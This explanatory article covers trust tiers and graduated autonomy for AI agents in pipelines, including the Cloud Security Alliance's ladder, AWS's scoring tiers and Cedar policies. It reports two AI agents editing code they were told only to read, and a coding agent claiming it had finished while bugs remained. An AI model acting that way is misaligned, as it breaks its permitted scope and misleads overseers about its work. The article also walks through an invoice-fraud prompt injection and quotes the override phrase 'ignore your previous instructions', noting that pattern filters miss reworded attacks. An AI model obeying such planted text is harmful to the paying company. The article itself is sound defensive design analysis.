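# Trust tiers for AI agents in multi-agent pipelines

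## Roles, trust and autonomy among AI agents that work together

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before planning the next step. Some organisations now chain agents together, so that one plans and delegates, others act and others check. A trust tier is a class of agents in such a chain that have the same permissions, get the same human review, or are relied on equally by the agents that use their output. Designers use tiers to decide which actions need a person's approval and how far one agent may build on another's work without checking it. The word "trust" covers both questions, and their answers differ often enough to cause problems. For example, a company can give an agent access to its bank account without having good reason to rely on the agent's calculations.

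### From one agent to a pipeline

Much of what an agent can do depends on software outside the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls the part that runs the agent's loop the harness. The harness turns the model's text into actions and turns the outcomes back into text for the model. It can also include checkpoints where an action waits for approval. If a model writes "send the payment", no payment is sent until the harness acts on that text, so the harness is the natural place to enforce a limit.

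In a pipeline, several agents pass work to one another to complete one task. The orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. An executor carries out an assigned part and can often change data or systems. A validator, also called a critic, grader or judge, checks another agent's output before it is used. Any agent that receives work from an orchestrator is a subagent.

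Claude Managed Agents, a service where developers run agents built on Anthropic's Claude models, has all of these roles. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a lead agent that investigates a software fault by sending subagents to examine the deployment history, error logs, metrics and support tickets in parallel. The developer can also write a rubric for a good result, and a separate grader scores the output against it. If the output falls short, the grader identifies what has to change and the agent tries again. The grader works in its own context window (the text a model can process at one time), so the first agent's reasoning cannot influence it. Anthropic reports that in its own tests of the product, this raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop.

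A separate checker is needed because agents are good at producing "things that look done", as Nowicki and Bhat (2026) write in *Outcomes*. Their example is a research brief with tidy footnotes that contains a quotation that no longer matches its source, or cites a press release when the original filing exists.

Fewer companies use multi-agent systems than product pages might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in insurance, finance, online retail and other industries, and found in mid-2026 that systems of deliberately connected agents were rare outside coding. When a customer-service system did have several agents, a router typically sent the whole query to one specialist agent, and often only one agent was active at a time. Much of the writing about trust tiers is therefore ahead of current practice.

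### Four things a tier can classify

An agent's most visible property is its role, or job in the pipeline, but a role name does not by itself limit what the agent can do. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature for developers, a root agent creates subagents with names such as "reviewer" or "tester", and every agent in the tree has the same tools, so the reviewer can do whatever the root agent can. By contrast, Anthropic's developer documentation describes a document reviewer that cannot alter files by accident because it has only a tool for reading them and a tool for searching them.

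These two reviewers differ in their permissions, meaning what each is technically able and allowed to read or change, including which data it can access. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues that permissions belong in fixed controls outside the agent, which determine the tools, operations and data it can reach. Unlike instructions in the prompt, these controls still hold if an attacker manipulates the model.

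An agent in a pipeline can have more access than its list of tools suggests. In Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, the documentation for Managed Agents, all the agents in a session share one filesystem and one set of stored credentials, and a developer limits an agent's access by declaring fewer tools and servers for it. In one example, the lead agent has no connection to GitHub, the code-hosting site, but it can assign work to a researcher subagent that has one. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for an agent that uses its permissions on behalf of a requester who lacks them. By default, the lead can also define new subagents while it works, and these get the lead's own tools, so the developer cannot limit their access individually.

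Autonomy is how much an agent can decide and do without a person's approval. Some schemes, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's four levels, give an agent more autonomy once it has built a good record.

Reliance is one agent's use of another's output without rechecking it. Reid and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical example. A contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot cannot book anything, so it sends a plain-text request to a booking agent, but the request omits the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent fills the gaps with its usual assumptions, treats the contractor as an executive from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had been required to fill in a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would have found two fields empty and asked for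 the missing information.

An agent's permissions are a poor guide to how much harm it can do. In this example, the chatbot had no power to spend money, but its output still determined how the money was spent. Similarly, a read-only agent at the start of a pipeline can mislead every agent after it.

Validators are hard to place on a single scale from low to high trust. To notice that a quotation in a brief no longer matches its source, a validator must open the original document, so it needs at least as much read access as the writer, and perhaps more. It doesn't need to edit the brief, so it has almost no permission to change anything, but other agents may rely completely on its verdict.

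### Agency and autonomy

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* distinguishes "agency" from "autonomy", which many writers treat as synonyms. It defines agency as the range of actions a system may take: which systems it can interact with, which operations it can perform and which resources it can modify. This is close to permission as defined above. Autonomy is how independently the system chooses and carries out actions within that range. Boundaries and permission systems limit agency, while autonomy calls for human oversight and controls on behaviour.

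AWS uses a calendar agent to show the progression. At first the agent can only look at two colleagues' calendars and suggest a time, and a person books the meeting. Next, the agent can send the invitation itself once the user approves. Then it books the best slot without asking. Finally, it acts without a request. A second agent summarises a video call, and the calendar agent finds in the summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday and books it. Moving from suggesting to sending with approval adds a permission. The next step mainly removes the approval, since the agent could already write to the calendar. In the last version, the calendar agent also relies on the second agent, so a mistake in the summary puts a mistaken meeting into six calendars.

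*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines agency more philosophically, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, but in its examples agency depends on the number of available tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a great deal of autonomy if it runs all day in the background of an application with nobody watching. An agent that has many tools but asks its user for feedback before using them has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

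AWS's matrix does not keep agency and autonomy separate, although its definitions do. Both rise together across the four scopes, from none to limited, high and full. The calculator agent fits none of these scopes well. Neither does an agent with very wide permissions that needs approval for every action, which is AWS's own example of how the two properties can differ. That agent would have to go into the second scope, which labels both properties "limited". A designer who sorts agents by scope therefore loses the distinction between agency and autonomy.

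### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what remains for the user to do. They imagine giving the same request five times to one agent, whose model, tools and computer stay fixed. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | Division of work | The research request |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports that the user opens |
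| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts; the user can take over at any time | The user edits the agent's plan, keeps the data analysis and hands over the reading |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The user comments on the plan and the findings but may have no way to edit them directly |
| L4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles and consequential actions | The agent asks for a login, and for a yes to the report format it has chosen |
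| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read logs and switch it off | The agent delivers a finished report |

An L3 agent asks what a report should contain, while an L4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation.

Graded scales of this kind are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts these five levels and traces the tradition back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The same role name can mean different things in different scales, however. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares Feng and colleagues' scale with others, including one where the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant and the agent leads.

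Their central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak agent can run unattended on a simple, well-defined job. Morris and colleagues, whose 2023 levels are also covered in *Defining AI Agents*, tie autonomy more closely to capability and expect higher levels of autonomy as capability grows.

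The fixed-agent example makes the claim plausible, but it is a thought experiment. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some practical support by applying the levels to 30 deployed products. Feng is an author of both works, and the index relies on public documentation and correspondence with developers, not on tests of the products. The clearest case is HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build their own agents. Whoever sets up a Breeze agent chooses whether its actions need approval, and by default they do. The index places Breeze at L1 to L3 while someone is designing an agent and at L5 once the agent runs on automatic triggers. ChatGPT ranges from L1 in ordinary chat to L3–L5 in its "deep research" mode, but this is weaker evidence because the two modes may differ in more than how often they consult the user.

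The original proposal also contains a tension. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy by running an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then with gradually more help from a user, until its success rate passes a threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. But a better model would need less help and so be assigned a higher level, even if its designer had changed nothing about when it must ask. The procedure measures how much autonomy an agent could manage, whereas a trust tier should depend on how much autonomy its designer has given it.

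Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. If a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. A payment agent that waits for an orchestrator's approval would therefore sit at L4, where the user is an approver, even though no person had seen the payment. A measure of autonomy used for human review has to count only approvals by people.

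### Old rules for dividing power, and three kinds of human review

Companies have long taken precautions against unreliable workers, and Reid and colleagues recommend extending two of these precautions to AI agents. Least privilege means giving each role only the permissions its job requires. Separation of duties means that no single actor can both initiate and approve a consequential action. For example, the clerk who enters a payment does not also approve it.

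Least privilege carries over well to AI agents, because a harness can withhold a tool from an agent more strictly than a manager can keep a clerk out of a filing cabinet. Separation of duties carries over less well, because it assumes that two actors will not make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues, as cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An agent that approves a payment may therefore miss the same error as the agent that proposed it, and the risk is presumably greater if both run on the same model.

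Human review comes in three forms. A person can approve an action before it happens, be notified afterward, or audit a record of it later. Only prior approval can stop the action, but it takes the most time, so most designers require it only for some actions. Staufer and colleagues found that command-line coding agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, while several browser agents stop only for risky steps such as logins and payments. Notification can be as simple as the automatic message that Managed Agents can send when a job is finished. Audits need good records, but only 10 of the 30 products in the index showed detailed traces of what the agent had done.

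Approval also loses value with repetition, and Feng and colleagues worry about users who click yes without reading. Reid and colleagues worry about agents that act faster than any reviewer can follow. Some approval steps are also only instructions to the model. For example, Managed Agents lets an agent launch a large background job with many subagents. Anthropic suggests telling the agent to describe its plan first and wait for a go-ahead, but warns in the same documentation that nothing enforces this, since the service has no approval step before such a job starts.

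### An invoice pipeline

Suppose a company pays its suppliers through four agents. A reader agent opens supplier emails and copies the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the bank account into a form. An orchestrator picks up the form and assigns the payment to a payment agent, which prepares the transfer. The harness holds each transfer until a validator agent checks and approves it.

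| Agent | Reads | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Supplier emails and attachments | The invoice form |
| Orchestrator | Invoice forms; the status of each task | The task list, where it creates and assigns work |
| Payment agent | Its assigned task; the invoice form | The company's bank balance, by sending money; the payment log |
| Validator | The proposed payment, the form, the original email, purchase orders, the supplier register, past payments | Its own verdict, pass or fail |

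The emails are untrusted input because anyone can write to the company's address, and a message may contain errors or hidden instructions. For example, a fraudster might send a convincing invoice in a real supplier's name with a new account number. The reader agent copies the number correctly, the orchestrator assigns the job, and the payment agent prepares a transfer that is within its permissions. If the validator only compares the transfer with the form, it finds no mismatch and the money goes to the fraudster. It would find the discrepancy by comparing the account number with the supplier register.

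The validator's wide reading access exposes it to any instructions hidden in the emails that the reader processes, because it has to open the same email to check whether the reader copied an invoice correctly. The validator also has more power than the table suggests. It cannot send money itself, but the harness releases money when the validator approves.

The table does not determine when a person checks the agents' work. The finance department could approve every transfer, approve only those above a certain sum, or read the payment log at the end of the month. The payment agent's autonomy would differ greatly among these cases, even though all four agents would have the same permissions.

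## The Cloud Security Alliance's four levels: autonomy earned by a track record

The finance department in the invoice example could at first require advance approval for all of the payment agent's transfers, then for fewer as the agent builds up a good record. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) turns this idea into a procedure, with four levels of autonomy and conditions for moving up. The Alliance publishes security guidance for the cloud industry. Josh Woodruff, who wrote the framework's announcement in February 2026, also runs a company that helps businesses adopt it.

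The framework extends Zero Trust, an approach to security in which no user or device gets access just because it is inside the company's network. Every agent needs a verified identity, a log of its actions, checks on its input and output data, a list of the resources it may reach, and a switch that stops it in under a second. These controls become stricter as the agent gains autonomy.

### From Intern to Principal

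Woodruff names the levels after jobs because he wants companies to treat an agent like a new employee.

| Level | What the agent may do | What a person does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read authorised data, analyse it, write reports and flag problems | Oversees the agent continuously | Monitoring security logs, summarising documents |
| Junior | Recommend actions and prepare them, but carry them out only after approval | Approves every action in advance | Drafting replies to customers, preparing purchase orders |
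| Senior | Carry out certain types of action within limits, and start other workflows | Receives a notice after the action | Paying refunds up to a limit, reordering stock |
| Principal | Direct its own work within one domain, and ask for temporary extra privileges | Sets strategy and handles unusual cases | Responding to security incidents, optimising a supply chain |

The largest change comes between Junior and Senior, when human review moves from before the action to after it. An agent has already paid a refund by the time anyone reads the notice about it, so the framework caps the size of each transaction.

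An Intern is safe only if software enforces its limits. In March 2026 RuleMesh, a vendor of compliance software, asked three coding agents to check a web application against 118 requirements based on European data-protection law. RuleMesh wanted them only to read the code and report on it, but two also edited it, according to the company's article *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026).

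Woodruff tried the framework on his own business. *We Built the Most Secure AI Agent We Could* describes an agent given a thirteen-step sales job, from a first enquiry to a draft proposal. As an Intern, the agent could read the enquiry and research the customer on public websites. Software outside the model stopped it from opening private client files, writing an email or creating another agent. The agent was still an Intern when he wrote the article.

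### The five gates

An agent must pass five gates before each promotion: performance, security, business value, incident record and sign-off.

| Condition | To Junior | To Senior | To Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the previous level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Accuracy | No requirement | Over 95% | Over 99% |
| Availability | Over 99% | Over 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Security | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | The same, plus penetration testing | The same, plus adversarial testing |
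| Business value | Success measures, a baseline and stakeholder approval | The same, plus a calculation of the return on investment | As for Senior |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | No critical incidents; causes of past problems found and fixes verified | As for Senior |
| Sign-off | Technical and business owners | The same, plus the security team | The same, plus the risk committee |

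An agent could go from Intern to Principal in 14 weeks, but the people listed in the last row can refuse to promote it even if its figures meet the requirements.

A weakness of the security gate is that adversarial testing, in which testers try to mislead the agent, becomes compulsory only before promotion to Principal. By then the agent has been acting without prior approval for at least eight weeks. A Senior agent could be paying refunds in response to customers' messages before the gates require anyone to test it with a deceptive one.

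The Cloud Security Alliance gives one example of the ladder in use, from an unnamed healthcare IT team. The team had recently had a near miss involving an automated workflow with too many permissions. The team's new agent spent two weeks observing and four weeks proposing fixes, and reviewers approved more than 95% of the proposals without changes. The account omits the number of proposals and how many of the approved fixes turned out to be right.

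### Demotion and new models

The rules for moving down are less clear. In its announcement, the Cloud Security Alliance requires that a Principal agent be demoted automatically after any significant incident. It also calls for agents to fall back to lower autonomy when problems occur, but it doesn't specify how far they fall or what happens when the company changes the underlying model.

RuleMesh gives more detailed rules in *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does*. A critical incident sends an agent at any level back to Intern, and three minor incidents in one evaluation period lower it by one level. Changing the model resets the evaluation entirely. RuleMesh has no affiliation with the Alliance, so these details are less certain than the four levels and the five gates.

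A reset would be sensible, since Woodruff warns that an agent's behaviour shifts when its model changes. But a company that switched models every three months would never have a Principal agent, because reaching that level takes at least 14 weeks. It would have to keep an older model, do without the highest level or skip the reset.

Demotion is also difficult to build. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the company's own toolkit for controlling agents with version 0.9.0 of the framework. It concludes that the toolkit meets the requirements for Senior agents, though some only partially. One gap is that the toolkit has several separate mechanisms for restricting an agent but no component that coordinates a demotion across them, so a demoted agent might keep some of its old powers.

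The Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (June 2026) keeps the four levels and the five groups of controls, and places them within a broader plan for how owners direct their agents.

### Similar ladders from AWS and Gartner

The Alliance matches its four levels to the four scopes in AWS's matrix of November 2025. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, published its own four levels in May 2026. All three scales start with agents that can only read and end with agents that act alone, but they define the levels in between differently.

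| What happens | Cloud Security Alliance | AWS | Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads and reports | Intern | Scope 1 | Observe |
| The agent recommends, and a person carries out the action | Junior | Scope 1 | Advise |
| The agent acts after a person approves | Junior | Scope 2 | Act with approval |
| The agent acts and then notifies a person | Senior | Scope 3 if a person started the task, otherwise Scope 4 | Act autonomously |
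| The agent acts, and a person reviews only exceptions and overall results | Principal | Scope 3 or 4, as above | Act autonomously |

The clearest boundary is prior approval. AWS's *A governance framework for building trustworthy agentic AI* places an agent in Scope 3 or higher if it can make any change without a person approving that specific change.

Above that boundary, AWS separates its top two scopes mainly by who starts the work, while the Alliance separates its top two levels by how closely people monitor it. An agent that reorders stock whenever supplies run low and emails the manager each time is a Senior agent under the Alliance's levels, but it looks more like AWS's Scope 4 because it starts its own work.

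AWS also recommends starting in the lower scopes and moving up gradually, but it ties progress to the company's confidence and security skills. It sets no minimum period or accuracy for the agent. AWS suggests controls that automatically require more approvals or remove some of the agent's powers when they detect a security problem, so that work can continue while people investigate.

Gartner expects failures mostly where companies do not distinguish an agent's ability to act from the scope of access they have given it, IT-Online reports. For example, one read-only agent might summarise a single document while another searches every employee's email. Neither can change anything, but a leak from the second would be far worse.

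At Gartner's lowest level, Observe, an agent uses only defined data sources, and only the person who made the request sees its output. The Alliance's Intern level also restricts what the agent reads, but not who sees the output. A read-only agent that passes its findings to a payment agent in a pipeline therefore no longer fits Gartner's lowest level.

Gartner also predicts that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or shut down autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident. This forecast suggests that demotion will be common and that the rules for it deserve as much care as the rules for promotion.

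### What an acceptance rate measures

The Cloud Security Alliance calls its 95% requirement for promotion to Senior an "acceptance rate" in the description of the Junior level and "accuracy" in the table of gates. The two measures are the same only if reviewers approve every correct recommendation and reject every wrong one.

Suppose reviewers read a share *r* of the recommendations and approve the rest unread. Of those they read, they reject all the wrong ones and no others. If the agent is wrong in a share *e* of cases, its acceptance rate is 1 − *re*. When reviewers read everything, the rate is above 95% only if the agent is wrong less than 5% of the time. But if they read one recommendation in five, an agent that is wrong 24% of the time still passes, with an acceptance rate of 95.2%.

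Careless reviewing therefore makes promotion easier, and promotion removes the need for prior approval. The Alliance lists approval fatigue among the main risks at the Junior level, and Gartner analyst Shiva Varma told IT-Online that approvals can create "a false sense of safety". But the gates include no check on the reviewers. A company could add one by having a second person examine a random sample of approved recommendations.

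An acceptance rate can also understate an agent's accuracy, since a reviewer may reject a good fix in favor of another. An agent at Senior level no longer needs approval, so there may be no acceptance rate to use for the 99% requirement. Someone would have to audit its completed actions and judge which were right, and the Alliance does not explain how to do this.

### Eight weeks without an incident

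An agent must also go at least eight weeks without a critical incident before promotion to Principal. This record is stronger evidence the more actions the agent took during that time.

Suppose each action has the same probability *p* of causing a critical incident, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* actions without an incident is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

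(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance.

An agent that takes 50 actions a day takes 2,800 in eight weeks. If none of them causes a critical incident, the upper bound on its critical incident rate is 3/2,800, or about 0.11% per action. At that rate, the agent would cause an incident about every 19 days, or nearly 20 a year. The true rate could be much lower, but the record alone cannot show that. An agent that causes one critical incident a year on average has about an 86% chance of going eight weeks without one.

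A less busy agent provides much weaker evidence. The gates set a minimum time but no minimum number of actions, so a Junior agent that makes three recommendations a week could be eligible for promotion after 12 recommendations. Even if all 12 were correct, its true error rate could be as high as 22% at the same level of confidence. The agent would need 59 correct recommendations in a row to show an accuracy above 95%, and 299 to show one above 99%.

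The calculation also assumes that future actions will resemble past ones. A refund agent's record from ordinary months is weak evidence of how it will handle a product recall, when thousands of customers write about a problem it has never seen. Errors are also not always independent. An agent that misunderstands one rule may make the same mistake every time that rule applies, and a hundred actions that never involved the rule would not reveal the misunderstanding.

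Attackers are a more serious problem because they choose the agent's inputs. An agent might fail on 0.11% of ordinary emails but close to 100% of the time on one carefully written email, and a fraudster who finds that email can send it repeatedly. A fraudster could also wait until the agent no longer needs approval.

A new model also voids the bound, because the old model produced the record. The new one may be better on average and still fail on a task the old one handled well.

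Even so, a record is much better than nothing. An agent that caused a critical incident once in every 100 actions would have practically no chance of completing 2,800 without one, so the eight weeks exclude very bad agents. A company that gives an agent full access on its first day cannot exclude even those. In *We Built the Most Secure AI Agent We Could*, Woodruff cites a figure from Gravitee that 86% of agents go into use with no security sign-off. If that is roughly right, most companies would gain from using the four levels despite the weak statistics.

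The early levels also limit the damage while the company collects evidence. An Intern's mistake produces a bad report, and a Junior agent's mistake produces a bad proposal that a reviewer can still reject.

It also helps if people make the decision and the record only informs it. Sato proposes this in Progressive Trust, an individual draft that the internet's standards body has not endorsed. The system uses an agent's history to recommend raising or lowering its authority, and a person decides. The Alliance's sign-off gate serves the same purpose if the people signing know how little a short record can prove.

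### Testing before deployment

A company can also test an agent on invented cases before giving it real work. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate based on such tests. The method starts from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and rules. For each regulation, a language model writes at least one case where the agent should apply the rule and one where it should detect a violation. If the regulation has a numerical threshold, such as the $10,000 at which American banks must report a cash transaction, the model adds cases just above and just below it. The model also writes attacks on each action the agent may take.

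A second language model call judges whether the agent passed each case. An agent that passes at least 95% of cases is approved for deployment. If it passes between 80% and 95%, a person has to decide, and below 80% the system blocks it. The certificate applies to one version of the agent's code, one model and one version of the ontology, and a change to any of them voids it.

Luong Tuan and Sanyal also define four levels of autonomy. A person approves every action at the lowest level and a plan at the next. At the third, the agent acts within limits but asks for help when its confidence is low. At the highest, it acts alone and reports afterwards. Each higher level requires more test cases and a higher pass mark. They did not test this design rule, and they leave the numbers for each level to the system's builders.

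This approach deals with some of the problems of a track record, because the company can test rare situations without waiting for them to occur and can test attacks before the agent has any power to act. In one example, an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An agent with this kind of fault can look reliable until it screens a name that triggers the fault.

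But tests only help if they cover the right cases. In a pilot, Luong Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 test cases under four conditions and compared them with 125 legal requirements, such as American health-privacy rules and Vietnamese insurance law. On average, a set of 30 cases based on the ontology covered 48.3% of the relevant requirements, while a set based on a range of imagined users covered 33.1%. Their design requires at least 95%.

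They also planted 25 faults in agents to see whether the tests would expose them. Test sets based on the ontology exposed 40% of the faults on average, while sets from a model given only the agent's role and industry exposed 48%. The pilot therefore did not support the hypothesis that an ontology improves fault detection. It evaluated only the test cases, not the whole certification system, much of which is still a proposal.

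An overall pass rate can also hide a serious weakness. If 4% of the cases concern sanctions, an agent could fail all of them and still be approved with a 96% pass rate. A company would need a separate requirement for the cases it must get right. It could also test an agent on attacks and rare cases before each promotion, then use the agent's record to find problems that nobody thought to test for.

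### Ranking agents that work together

The four levels rank each agent individually. A Senior agent may coordinate with other agents "within limits", which the Cloud Security Alliance does not define. Only a Principal agent may coordinate complex workflows. Similarly, AWS lists autonomous orchestration of several agents only in Scope 4.

This makes the invoice pipeline hard to classify. The reader agent only reads emails and fills in a form, as an Intern might, but the form leads to a payment, and an Intern may not create records or start workflows. On a strict reading, the reader is either a Senior agent or a Junior agent that needs approval for each form. A pipeline of only Interns and Juniors would therefore need a person at every handover, which would remove much of the reason for building it.

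Orchestrators have a related problem because an Intern cannot assign work to other agents, so its record doesn't show how well it would assign it. It can start building that record as a Senior agent, but how much experience it gets with complex workflows depends on the undefined limits.

Subagents may not last long enough to build a track record. An orchestrator can create a subagent for a task that takes ten minutes, while promotion from Intern takes at least two weeks. The company could keep a record for the subagent's definition, meaning its model, instructions and tools, and apply it to every copy. This would not work for subagents that the orchestrator defines as it goes along.

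The ladder has no level for validators, and its accuracy requirement suits them badly. Suppose 2% of the transfers in the invoice pipeline are wrong. A validator that approves every transfer is right 98% of the time, above the 95% needed for promotion to Senior. Better measures would be the share of bad transfers it catches and the share of good ones it blocks.

Woodruff's trial included an agent in this role. He recounts in *We Built the Most Secure AI Agent We Could* that a coding agent reported it had finished when its code still contained five bugs. A lead agent with a stronger model caught and fixed them. The four levels describe what that lead agent may do, but not how to decide how far to rely on its checks.

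One agent's record can also depend on the others. The payment agent may have had a clean eight weeks because the reader filled in the forms correctly. If the company then gave the reader a new model, the reset rule RuleMesh describes would apply only to the reader. The payment agent would keep its level, even though its forms now came from a model with no record.

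## Amazon's graduated autonomy: tiers set by a running trust score

Each promotion on the Cloud Security Alliance's ladder takes weeks and requires sign-off from several people. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published in August 2026, describes a design that automates most of this process. Software scores an agent's recent actions, converts the score into one of four tiers, and changes the agent's permissions whenever the tier changes.

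In the post, AWS describes its own design, which is built from products it sells. The post reports no results from running the system, and there seems to be no independent evaluation so far. AWS offers its weights and thresholds as a starting template and gives no evidence that they separate reliable agents from unreliable ones.

### The scoring engine

The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the agent's last 50 actions. It is a weighted average of five dimensions.

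| Dimension | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether completed tasks match the expected outcome |
| Safety | 20% | Whether the agent stays within its boundaries and permitted tools; signs of hostile content |
| Consistency | 20% | How little the agent's pattern of tool use changes |
| Compliance | 20% | Whether the agent reasons before acting and follows its guardrails |
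| Efficiency | 15% | Whether it avoids needless retries and waste |

Some of these are only loosely connected to good work. An agent that makes the same mistake every day is consistent, for example. Accuracy is also hard to measure on live work, because nobody has written down the expected outcome of a real invoice in advance.

An agent with a safety score of zero and full marks elsewhere would still total 80. AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it loses its tier whatever its total. The post doesn't say what the minimum is. Operator rejections also cap the safety score, so an agent that has 30% of its proposed actions rejected cannot score above 70.

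### The four tiers

| Tier | Score range | Score needed to enter | Permissions and human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | None | Reads and lists only; sees two tools |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | 46 | Can also write; a person approves high-risk actions in advance |
| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | 76 | Can execute and modify; the system flags anomalies for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | 96 | Full access; people only audit afterwards |

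Every new agent starts at T1, however well it did in tests. To enter a higher tier, its score must be five points above the bottom of that tier's range and stay above that mark for the whole window of 50 actions. It loses the tier only when its score falls below the range. An agent scoring 93 may therefore be in T3 on its way up or in T4 on its way down. This gap stops agents near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

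The weights make the top tier easier to reach than its name suggests. An agent with full marks on the other four dimensions has a total of 75 + 0.25 × accuracy. It can enter T4 with an accuracy of 84%, which gives a total of 96, and stay there until its accuracy falls to 64%. The Cloud Security Alliance requires over 99% for its highest level.

Promotion can also be very fast. If each step takes one full window, an agent that takes 50 actions a day could go from T1 to T4 in three days, compared with 14 weeks on the Alliance's ladder. Fifty actions without a failure are weak evidence of reliability, because the true failure rate could still be almost 6% by the calculation used for the Alliance's gates. The first 50 are even weaker evidence, because a T1 agent can only read, which shows little about how well it would write.

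The system immediately demotes an agent if its safety drops below the floor or if the system detects an injection, which is text containing instructions meant to hijack the agent. This is sensible when the agent has obeyed the instructions, but a reader agent might also lose its tier for doing its job if it accurately copies a hostile sentence from an email into a form. Anyone who can email the company could send such a sentence.

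### The check before execution

A score describes past actions, so AWS adds a check on each new one. Before a tool runs, software looks for six things:

- known injection phrases in the call, where a single match blocks it
- passwords, private keys and similar secrets in the call
- tools that look destructive
- a departure from the agent's usual choice of tools
- a mismatch between the agent's stated confidence and its past accuracy
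- missing reasoning before the action

Overconfident failures cost an agent twice the normal penalty.

These checks are quick, but they run inside the agent's own process and rely heavily on patterns. They easily catch an email that reads "ignore your previous instructions," but a polite note claiming that the supplier has changed banks contains no pattern for them to match. AWS describes the checks as a first filter and relies on the next layer to stop what they miss.

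### Cedar, and why a rule outside the model holds

Cedar is an open-source language, developed by AWS, for writing rules about who may do what. Each rule either permits or forbids a type of request under stated conditions. Anything that no rule permits is denied, and one matching "forbid" overrides any number of "permits". A limit for the payment agent, adapted from AWS's examples about refunds, could look like this:

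```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SendPayment",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 5000 };
```

The rule runs in a gateway between the agent and its tools. Suppose the payment agent misreads an invoice for $480.00 and requests a transfer of $48,000. The gateway blocks the transfer because it exceeds the $5,000 limit, regardless of how confident the agent is or how convincing its explanation is.

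AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted actor because it cannot reliably tell commands from data. Limits written into a prompt fail for the same reason. Checks in each tool's code are more reliable, but they are hard to audit when they are spread across dozens of tools.

The tiers work by adding and removing Cedar rules. One rule forbids an agent on probation from writing, executing or deleting. Promotion removes that rule, and demotion puts it back. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the current rules always forbid, so the agent is unlikely to try them. In an emergency, an operator can add one rule that denies everything, usually within seconds. For T2, the AWS post does not explain which component holds a high-risk action until a person approves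 it.

A Cedar rule applies only to requests that pass through the gateway. Cedar also leaves out stateful operations, so the rule above can't account for earlier payments and would allow ten transfers of $4,800 in a row. Another component would have to keep a running total.

People can also write the wrong rule. In one of AWS's examples, a shop forbids bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone then adds a condition so that the ban applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The new rule allows an order of 73 units that the old one blocked, even though the added condition looks like an extra restriction. Because Cedar is simple, software can translate the rules into mathematical formulas and prove that the new version permits more. It can also find rules that contradict each other or allow everything, but it can't detect that the finance department typed 5,000 when it meant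 500.

Cedar guarantees only that a T4 agent gets exactly T4's permissions. Whether the agent should be in T4 still depends on the score.

### After the action, and before the next version

After each tool call, the system scores the result on eight signals, including retries, changes in behaviour and whether a person overrode the agent. It records the agent's reasoning, the tool and input it chose, the rule that allowed the action, the result and the effect on the score. It also saves the state of the data before the action so operators can restore it.

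The system also mixes invented cases, called honeypots, into a small share of the live traffic. The correct handling of each case is known in advance, so the software can compare the agent's sequence of tool calls with the expected one. AWS keeps these results out of its production metrics, but its diagram shows them going back to the scoring engine, so it is unclear how much a failed honeypot lowers the score.

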